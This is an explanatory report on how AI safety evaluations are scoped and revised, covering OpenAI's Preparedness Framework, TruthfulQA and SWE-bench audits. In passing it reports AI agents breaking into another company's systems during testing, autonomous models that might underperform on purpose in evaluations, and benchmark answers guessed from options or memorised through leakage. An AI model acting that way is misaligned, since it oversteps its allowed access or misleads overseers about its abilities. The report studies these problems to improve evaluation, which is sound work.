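# Who can revise the scope of AI safety evaluations, and how evaluation frameworks stay tied to their first threat models

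## Evaluation scope, threat models and the people who set them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. AI companies test their own models before release, government institutes test models that companies give them access to, and academic groups publish test sets that anyone can use. An evaluation's scope consists of the risks it addresses, its account of how each risk would lead to harm, the tests it uses, and the systems and stages of development it covers. The people who set that scope often had much weaker models in mind. The power to revise it may lie with the company whose model is being tested, with a regulator or a minister, or with the researchers who wrote the questions.

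A threat model describes how a harm would come about, including who or what causes it, by what means and in what setting. A proxy task is a safe, measurable task that stands in for a dangerous one, such as making a pathogen. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A benchmark score does not by itself require anyone to act. Companies attach consequences to test results through a safety framework, a published policy that states which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, covers twelve companies with such policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The most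 common threat models among them are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

The scope of an evaluation is set early and carries over into later work. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) place scoping in the planning stage of risk management, before any search for hazards. They point out that planning determines which impacts get emphasis, whom the assessors consult, which tools they use and how much risk they will accept.

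### From a feared harm to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model in four steps. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. The biological threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), shows how heavily each step depends on assumptions.

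The chain starts with a harm. OpenAI reserves this framework for "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A poisoning that killed two hundred people would not meet that definition. OpenAI handles smaller harms under other policies.

The threat model for the level OpenAI calls High is terrorism by non-state actors using known biological or chemical agents. It excludes state weapons programmes and accidents in legitimate laboratories. OpenAI turns this threat into a capability threshold, which a model meets if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) enough help to create a known threat. The help must be counterfactual, meaning more than the person would have had from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI doesn't specify how much more.

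A higher level, Critical, covers experts who develop a highly dangerous new agent, and models that can carry out the whole production cycle without a human. A model that helps an expert with a known agent meets neither the High nor the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a level for that case, "medium", and OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, as METR records. The 2025 version dropped the level. OpenAI explained that "low" and "medium" had played no operational part in its work, which is probably true, since neither blocked a release. But the change also removed experts working with known agents from the thresholds, and a reader who looked only at the list of risks would not notice.

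The proxy tasks follow five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts wrote questions on topics such as laboratory troubleshooting, and other tests check whether the model can use tools, for instance to order materials online. Most of these tests are automated, with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance and calls "indicative thresholds". Slower "deep dives", which may include laboratory studies, check the automated results. A model that answers troubleshooting questions correctly may still not help a novice succeed in the laboratory, and only the laboratory studies come close to testing whether it does. Chemical weapons are covered less well, because OpenAI prioritises biological tests, considering biological threats potentially more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. The tests could therefore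 miss a model that is unusually strong in chemistry but ordinary in biology.

Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and makes a "holistic" judgment, informed but not bound by the scores. It sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. The board can reverse the decision.

### A comparison fixed in 2021

The first version of the threshold did not include a date. In 2023 OpenAI compared its models with "textbooks, search engines" and sketched a test in which biology students used either a search engine alone or a search engine plus GPT. The comparison group in such a test would use whatever search engine was available at the time. By 2025 the baseline had become the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

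Fixing the baseline date keeps small increases in harm from adding up unnoticed. If each new model were compared with a world that already contains its predecessor, ten increases could each pass as negligible while their sum was large. But a fixed date gets harder to use every year. A tester in 2026 cannot easily give volunteers the internet of 2021, and the wording does not settle on which side of the comparison newer non-AI tools belong. Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold, which METR quotes, measures added harm against a baseline "without generative AI". That seems the better formula, because it keeps earlier chatbots out of the baseline but lets other new tools in.

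OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, repeats the High threshold, including the 2021 wording, almost word for word as "Tier 2". Yet it starts from a much smaller harm, an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the 2025 framework starts at thousands of deaths. One would expect the smaller harm to need a lower threshold, or at least a new argument for the old one, but the newer document contains neither.

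Like the biology category, OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement has a date in it. Its High threshold compares the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers with their output in 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of the whole framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, while the replacement was still in draft, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing framework to place the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

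### Four layers of scope

The example suggests that scope can stick, or move, at four separate layers, often under different people's control.

The most visible part of a framework's scope is its list of risks. METR's comparison shows how much these lists differ. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also includes manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its own list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned a team to look for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version of its framework has no workstream by that name. It instead has research categories, which are risks that OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for.

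Each entry on the list rests on a threat model, which can leave out as much as the list does. At the High level, OpenAI's entries for biology and cybersecurity both call for protection against theft of the model and misuse by people, but the cybersecurity entry also calls for protection against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this last kind of safeguard. The biological threat model therefore largely leaves out a model that acts on its own.

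The conditions under which evaluators run a test can matter more than its questions. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws known as buffer overflows. Researchers at Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and prompts, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use the case to show that a failed test does not set an upper limit on a model's ability. OpenAI likewise treats its own results as a lower bound. It describes most of its tests in the reports it issues with each model rather than in its framework, so it can replace a test without amending the framework.

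The remaining layer is the set of systems and stages that the tests cover, which OpenAI has narrowed and then widened. In 2023 it promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, including at every doubling of effective computing power. Its 2025 framework focused on deployment. It covered models bound for release and major internal agents, with a test partway through development only if forecasts suggested a severe risk at that stage. The scope grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and external release.

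### Why a scope might outlast its reasons

Lock-in occurs when an evaluation keeps its original scope after the risks or the systems have changed. Five causes look plausible, and each would leave different evidence in the record.

1. Measurability. Developers admit only risks they can measure. OpenAI makes this one of its five conditions for tracking a risk. It moved nuclear weapons off its tracked list in 2025 partly because it could not study them fully outside a classified setting, though it also cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material. If this is the cause, a risk should enter the scope when someone builds a test for it, whatever harm has happened in the meantime.
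2. Comparability. A score means little except beside earlier scores, and new test items break the series. Benchmark authors should then keep items they know to be faulty, or issue a new version and let the old one run on beside it.
3. Cost. Expert-written questions and laboratory studies take money and months. Revisions should follow budgets and staff more closely than they follow evidence.
4. Law and contract. Once a scope stands in a statute, a code or an access agreement, changing it needs the consent of several parties. Delays should match legislative or contractual timetables.
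5. Control by the tested party. Where the developer holds revision authority, the entitlement to change the scope, additions that bring new duties should come late and removals early.

These can operate together, and the first and third will be hard to tell apart, because when nobody can measure a risk, often nobody has paid to measure it. Law and developer control work against each other. A legislature that writes a list of risks into law stops the company from shortening it, but also makes it slower for anyone to add to it.

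A scope that is easy to change is also easy to narrow when a result is inconvenient. When OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion under its framework in 2025, its recent models had already risen to "medium" in that category, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted. The timing does not prove a motive, and OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. But outsiders have little to go on beyond the timing, the stated reason, and whether the developer keeps publishing results under the old scope. Whatever its faults, the 2021 baseline prevents anyone at OpenAI from quietly shrinking a model's measured effect by comparing it with last year's model.

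Under the same framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a model at the High level without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Competitors' releases can therefore change the safeguards the framework requires, but not how it measures capability.

### Could a developer defend the claim that it missed nothing?

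Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose to address the problem through regulation. They start from an inference that evaluators seldom state, which is that a model is probably safe to deploy if evaluators could not get it to do the proxy tasks. For an existing model, this inference needs at least three assumptions: the evaluators considered every relevant route to harm, failure at the proxy task implies failure at the dangerous one, and the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models need seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

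They argue that a regulator should make developers publish and defend these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence. Developers could withhold details that would alert attackers to new methods. If the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, or the developer cannot justify its assumptions, development should stop.

The assumption of comprehensive threat modelling matters most for scope because the tests cannot correct it. If nobody lists a route to harm, no proxy task tests for it. Barnett and Thiergart cautiously conclude that the assumption can be justified for misuse by people, since evaluators need to find only the routes that an attacker could find. Evaluators have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to retrain it for dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's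 weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. The assumption is even harder to justify for attacks by states, because state attackers' abilities are classified. In a follow-up paper, Barnett and Thiergart judge it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important routes or fail to draw out what a model can do.

They are more doubtful about systems that act on their own. The assumption may be substantially harder to justify for an existing model, they write, because such a system might find routes that no human has thought of. They consider it infeasible to justify for future models, since no method predicts when a model will become able to use a route its evaluators did not consider. They also see no clear way, at present, to justify the other two assumptions for autonomous systems, which might reach a dangerous result without the skills that the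 proxy task measures, or underperform on purpose during a test.

These doubts make the proposal far more demanding than it first appears. Barnett and Thiergart present it as a practical measure for transparency, but they also want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this for autonomous systems. Together, these positions amount to a halt. A regulator who does not want a halt could adopt only the disclosure part. Anyone adopting either version would have to settle what the paper leaves open, including who appoints the reviewers and what probability counts as very high.

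Developers can more easily defend a claim of completeness for a narrow threat model than for a broad one. OpenAI could make a respectable case that it has covered the ways a novice might misuse a chatbot to produce a known agent, but it would struggle to do the same for experts, states and the model itself. A rule that rewarded well-defended assumptions could therefore push developers to narrow their threat models, unless they also had to defend what they left out. Barnett and Thiergart's wording does require this, because it covers all exploitable routes. A regulator who weakened it to "all routes within the stated threat model" would lose most of the benefit.

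A developer could honestly defend a more modest claim, that by a given date, named experts with a given level of access had searched for a given time and found these routes. That claim describes a search and goes out of date, so outsiders have grounds to ask for another search. OpenAI comes closest in its governance framework, where it commits to documenting why it accepts a model's remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It makes no such commitment about whether its risk categories, or the underlying threat models, are complete.

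## TruthfulQA: a safety test built around one older model

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to expose one weakness in language models, and they used the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to decide which were hard enough. They control the official question file, but anyone can download it and run the test however they like.

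TruthfulQA tests for what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model gives because they are common in its training text. A language model learns to predict what people write, so if people often write that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a good predictor will write it too. Ordinary errors have a different cause. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the answer is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough, and a larger model would probably do better. But a larger model should also be a better imitator, so Lin and colleagues expected imitative falsehoods to become more common as models grew. They wanted to measure a problem that developers could not solve just by building bigger models.

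### How GPT-3 shaped the questions

TruthfulQA combines two groups of questions. The first group began as questions that some people were expected to get wrong. These were put to GPT-3 several times, and the ones it consistently answered correctly were removed, which left 437 "filtered" questions. Another 380 were written using what was learned from this process, but were not tried on the model.

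The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. The human baseline of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. With the question-answering prompt used to filter the questions, the same model scored 20%. "No comment" also counts as truthful. When answers had to be both true and informative, the best model scored 21% and the human 87%.

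Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. For GPT-3, the filtering accounts for some of this pattern. *TruthfulQA* reports average truth scores from 0 to 1. On all 817 questions, GPT-3's score falls with each increase in size, from 0.330 to 0.209. On the unfiltered questions, it falls from 0.378 to 0.258, then rises slightly to 0.284 for the largest version. The rise is too small to prove much, but it would be expected if the filter had made its target, the largest version, look worse than the smaller ones. The filter can't explain the whole pattern, because the largest GPT-3 still did worse than the smallest on unfiltered questions, and so did the largest GPT-Neo/J model, which was never used for filtering.

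TruthfulQA also tested whether odd wording explained the false answers. Changing one to three words turned each misconception question into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these controls. The threat model therefore had decent support for the models of 2021.

### What changed after GPT-3

The trend soon reversed. After the benchmark came out, other researchers ran it on models trained to follow instructions or equipped with a web browser. These models scored higher, and among the largest of them truthfulness rose with size. Lin and colleagues had predicted that fine-tuning would help and that size alone would not. The second prediction has held up less well, since *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that even base models, which are trained only to predict text, now seem to improve as they grow.

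Chat models can still repeat misconceptions, but most people no longer use systems that only imitate their training text. TruthfulQA expressly excluded long-form writing and extended conversation, which are now everyday uses. Its scoring method is also dated. Because human grading is expensive, TruthfulQA uses a smaller GPT-3 trained to mark answers true or false. This grader agreed with human graders 90–96% of the time on the models of that period, but it had seen few long or qualified answers, which chat models write constantly, and often misjudged them.

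Leakage is also a concern, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and later training data may well contain them. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much this has raised scores, because developers seldom publish their training data. One benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took the extreme view that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone.

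### Picking the answer without seeing the question

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA to test written answers, but they also supplied a multiple-choice version. In the MC1 form, one option is correct and the rest are false. Their software scored each option separately, by the probability the model assigned to it. Later users commonly showed the model all the options at once, so it could compare them.

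TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how much those comparisons could reveal. TurnTrout is the online name of the researcher Alex Turner, who did the analysis with Mark Kurzeja. One of their examples concerns turning water into wine, and its four options amount to:

1. No, it is impossible.
2. Yes, miracles allow it.
3. Yes, Jesus did it.
4. Yes, it is possible.

Suppose a solver sees only these options and knows that exactly one is correct. If option 2 were true, option 4 would be too, so option 2 must be wrong. Option 3 is wrong for the same reason. Guessing between the remaining two raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%. Three of the four options begin with "yes", so the solver then picks the odd one out, which begins with "no" and is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. This method requires no opinion about miracles and doesn't test whether the model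 would repeat the myth.

On the 256 questions Turner examined, random guessing would score 22.4%. Always picking the odd one out scored 73%, and combining the two rules would in theory score 79.6%. A program that had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules without seeing the questions scored 66.6%. For comparison, GPT-4 had scored about 60% at its release, and the best published result in November 2024 was 80.8%. Turner later said the 79.6% was probably a slight overestimate because of a flaw in how he had labelled some items.

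Evans and colleagues saw a draft of the critique and responded within days of its publication in January 2025. They issued a binary version that pairs each correct answer with one false answer, picked by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in length and format. They strongly recommend the new version but think past results are probably valid. They argue that if the extra options had given models useful clues, capable models should have scored higher with them, but nearly all scored higher on the binary version.

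This argument is weaker than it looks because guessing scores 50% with two options and about 22% with the original set, so even models that exploited some clues should score higher on the binary version. Scores on the two versions also correlate closely, which is better evidence. The correlation suggests that the shortcuts did not greatly change how models ranked, but it is weaker evidence of whether any given score was too high.

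The binary version has its own shortcuts. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer text, including its length, its hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negations help because the truth about a misconception often begins with "no", as in the wine example.

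*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to answer from the options alone, and it did even better. Namjoo and colleagues report that it reached 83%. That figure is harder to interpret, because a language model may recognise a true statement without seeing the question, and recognising true statements is close to what the test is meant to measure. The six-feature classifier's score can't be explained this way.

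Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, keeping 476 of 790. The classifier then did little better than chance, while the ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same. So the leak seems to affect what a score means more than how models rank.

### Safety or general ability?

Even a clean version of TruthfulQA might measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow models' general abilities. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

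They first put the scores of *m* models on *b* ordinary capability tests into a matrix *B* and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Next, they find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. Finally, they rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

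The capability tests numbered twelve, among them school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. For the 26 chat models in the study, the first component captured 70.8% of the variation in scores. The results differed greatly from one safety benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capabilities, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
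| ANLI | Inference problems chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| GCG | Automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general ability than capability tests typically did with each other. It also correlated at 83.1% with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measure capability.

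ANLI has a history much like TruthfulQA's. Its makers collected examples that fooled the leading models of the time, including BERT-Large and RoBERTa. Ren and colleagues suggest that such tests may once have measured something distinct from general capability but no longer do. GCG, by contrast, uses a model's internal calculations to search for a new attack, and its results do not rise with capability. It seems that a fixed list of one model's failures becomes an ordinary test of capability once developers have moved past that model.

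There are two reasons not to read too much into the correlation. First, the chat models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Across such a range, larger models will score higher on almost any test that needs knowledge, and the correlation among frontier models of similar ability could be much lower. The second reason comes from Evans and colleagues. A good score requires both knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth. If every developer trained that tendency into its models, the remaining differences in score would come mostly from knowledge, even if the training had made all the models more truthful.

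That is a fair defence of the benchmark as a training target, but it doesn't justify a developer citing a higher score as evidence that its new model is safer, which is the use that worried Ren and colleagues. They also note that researchers commonly use TruthfulQA in experiments on "deception". The benchmark scores answers against the facts, not against what a model might "know", so it cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake.

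### Why old tests stay in use

TruthfulQA comes with widely used testing software, including the lm-evaluation-harness and the safety portion of OpenCompass, so researchers can run it without reconsidering whether it suits their purpose. In January 2025 Turner counted 202 search results that mentioned both TruthfulQA and one of its original multiple-choice formats. The public leaderboard LLM-Stats still ranked models by TruthfulQA in May 2026, when the top score was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small IBM model. That is well below the best multiple-choice result of 2024, most likely because the strongest models are missing from the list, though the formats may also differ.

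Old records can also make a test look less saturated than it is. A Stanford database, AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, stores the original multiple-choice results of 150 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard and marks the benchmark as not saturated. This may be true for those models, but it is weak evidence about newer ones.

Other benchmarks have also stayed in use after becoming outdated. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output, could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used after 2024. In computer security, researchers relied for more than a decade on intrusion-detection datasets that had become obsolete within two years, according to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026).

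The interviews by Li and colleagues give some idea of why authors let this happen. Of five developers of safety benchmarks, only one regularly updated his, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The others had made no changes since publication and planned none, although they knew about leakage and saturation. They said that updating took time and money and brought no reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. With only five developers, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, the interviews cannot show how common this is. Still, a lack of feedback from users is a plausible separate cause of lock-in, because even an author with money to spare would not know that a revision was worth making.

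The interviewees who worked in industry ran their own safety evaluations with internal methods, such as attack exercises, user logs and feedback, instead of published benchmarks. They kept adapting these methods. If that is typical, public tests stay fixed partly because the people with the best evidence for changing them work on internal methods instead and do not publish that work.

Commercial interest also discourages change. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies have little reason to abandon a test on which their models look good, and that a change would interrupt leaderboards and undermine earlier claims. They also suspect benchmark authors of protecting their own reputations. TruthfulQA's creators are a counterexample, since they helped publicise its flaw.

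### Who can retire a benchmark

Turner's critique prompted the first major change to the multiple-choice test, more than three years after its release. The authors changed the format but kept the misconceptions and the threat model. They could not withdraw the old version from people who already had it. Their influence had been limited from the start. The paper says that prompts should contain no examples from the benchmark, but some researchers ignored this.

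San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal procedure for retiring benchmarks. Someone assesses the benchmark, publishes a report with reasons and alternatives, and notifies users. Retirement can be full or partial. In a partial retirement, the benchmark's authors repair it and keep the sound items. The proposal builds on Luccioni and colleagues (2022), who called for a central repository of retired datasets and for each dataset to have a retirement plan from its creation. It also draws on BetterBench, a 2024 review in which Reuel and colleagues examined 24 benchmarks and found serious flaws even in common ones.

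Two of the proposed grounds for retirement would lead to different verdicts on TruthfulQA. Statistical bias, such as the pattern of negations, is usually a reason to repair a test. A failed assumption is usually a reason to retire it fully, and TruthfulQA's assumption that larger models will repeat more falsehoods no longer holds. Some items have also gone out of date. Turner found 19 questions among his 256 that lacked a necessary date, including one about the most recent pandemic, and judged that the answers to about 15 could plausibly change.

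San Joaquin and colleagues propose that a benchmark's authors would normally start the process of retiring it, but governments, industry bodies or public-interest groups could also do so, particularly when the authors have moved on. In their most detailed example, the European Union's AI Office keeps a list of retired safety tests, hears appeals, and sets a deadline for developers to update their published results. Their sample reports are partly fictional and concern the coding benchmark SWE-bench, though OpenAI did abandon its Verified edition in 2026. Li and colleagues found that there are still no settled norms for when to revise or retire safety benchmarks.

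An official list would solve the problem of abandoned tests, but it would also give a public body power over which results count. The appeals process for authors is therefore important, because a developer with a poor score would have a strong reason to lobby for the test to be retired.

### The case for keeping an old test

People usually argue for keeping a test because it lets them compare models over time. Replacing it interrupts that comparison unless someone also runs the new test on the old models. San Joaquin and colleagues think this is easier than it sounds, because researchers can run a new benchmark on earlier models immediately, without any new training. They are right about models that anyone can download. But when a company withdraws a model that outsiders could use only through its servers, the old scores may be all that is left, and they are useful for comparison only if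 later testers keep the same questions, prompts and format.

Detecting regressions is a better reason to keep using TruthfulQA. Evans and colleagues report that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that the later stages of training improve truthfulness in a way the test can detect. If a developer changed those stages and the score fell sharply, something would probably have gone wrong. The test can serve this purpose even if it is saturated, because it does not need to rank the models that pass. But a model that has memorised leaked answers could still pass after its general truthfulness had declined. New questions on the same misconceptions would guard against that, though they would take work to write.

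The original TruthfulQA paper claimed that a low score reveals a weakness, but that a high score does not show a model will be truthful in a specialised field. This modest claim still holds up. A developer could keep running the test and investigate any drop in score, without basing safety claims on a rise.

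## SWE-bench Verified and METR's task suite: tests that models outgrew

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix bugs in real software. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released it in 2023, using bugs that people had reported in twelve open-source Python projects and programmers had since fixed. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs two groups of tests on the new code, none of which the model can see. Tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it check whether the bug is gone. Tests that passed both before and after check whether the model's fix has broken anything else.

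More than half of the 2,294 problems come from just two of the twelve projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy.

### How a coding test came to measure autonomy

In 2024 OpenAI's safety framework had a risk category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes unaided software engineering as a key component of the "medium" level in that category, and SWE-bench as one of several evaluations that tracked it. But OpenAI had found that SWE-bench marked some correct fixes as wrong. Such errors matter more in a safety test than on a leaderboard, because a model that looks weaker than it is may not trigger the precautions it should.

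OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the problems. Three of them labelled each problem, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3% of the problems, mostly because the tests might reject valid fixes or because the description left out information needed to solve the problem. OpenAI kept 500 of the rest and published them in August 2024, with help from SWE-bench's creators, as SWE-bench Verified.

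GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Verified has a larger share of easy problems, which may explain some of the rise. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones.

The set had obvious limits as a measure of autonomy. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI acknowledged that the benchmark covered a narrow part of the medium level, and did not specify in its announcement what score would place a model at that level. OpenAI dropped its medium levels in 2025 but kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores until early 2026. By then, the scores were mainly used to compare new models with old ones.

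### The 2026 audit

The best score had reached 74.9% by the second half of 2025 but rose only to 80.9% over the next six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the problems (59.4%) to be seriously flawed.

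In 49 of these, the tests checked for details that a correct fix did not need. One problem was to make a code-diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. Another 26 problems had tests for things the description did not mention. In one, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven had assorted flaws.

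All 82 problems had passed the 2024 check, in which a single reviewer could veto a problem. The later audit probably caught them partly because model failures had become more informative. When GPT-4o was failing two-thirds of the set, a failure was weak evidence that the problem was flawed. By 2026 strong models failed so few problems that each repeated failure was worth investigating.

OpenAI also checked whether the problems had leaked into models' training data. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem, to see whether they could recall details they had not been given. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to recite its description and the corrected code. The models had therefore seen some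 of the material in training, but the test didn't show how much this affected their scores. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that leakage was likely because the problems came from public websites.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

### What a score above 84% means

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If none of them could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scored 90% would have solved 450 problems, including at least 32 of the flawed ones. It might have memorized the answers, or used the project's conventions to guess what the tests checked for.

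Scores above 84% therefore need explaining, but 84% isn't a strict ceiling. OpenAI described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the problem description did not clearly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it, which suggests its training data included the release notes.

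Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score. Over the preceding six months, the best score rose by 6.0 points, or 30 problems. An effect of that size could hide half a year of progress or be mistaken for it, even at scores well below 84%. These figures don't prove that the improvement came from leakage, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

The audit also does not give an error rate for the whole set. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where flaws were most likely, and did not audit the other 362. Some of those may also have flawed tests, which o3 passed because it had seen the answer.

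### A successor that lasted five months

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had checked the new test for leakage and found fewer and milder cases, but it did not report any audit of the test's grading.

That audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

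Here the best score was already above the supposed ceiling. The best model scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound on the lower count of broken tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 on the engineers' count. Some broken tasks had tests lax enough to pass an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, so on their count the model must also have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault.

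Overly strict tests make a model look weaker than it is, while lax tests and leakage make it look stronger. These errors may not cancel out, so a score of 80% on such a benchmark could overstate or understate the ability relevant to a safety framework.

SWE-bench Pro's problems come from how it was built. Like its predecessor, it took tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change and settle many details in conversation. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch to test models. These cost more, and OpenAI did not name one to replace SWE-bench Pro.

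### Who could retire SWE-bench Verified

The team that created SWE-bench had the best claim to change the benchmark, and over the years it fixed many problems that did not run properly. But the team was still using the benchmark when OpenAI stopped using it. Four days earlier, Willison had reported that the team had just run its own leaderboard on the current generation of models. He welcomed this because the scores did not come from the models' developers.

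OpenAI's withdrawal carried weight because it had helped make the Verified set and was its most prominent user. But it also competes on the same leaderboard, and a company whose progress on a test has slowed has an obvious reason to call the test broken. The evidence is good enough that this motive hardly matters, because OpenAI named problems that anyone can inspect and published evidence of leakage in its own model as well as in its rivals' models.

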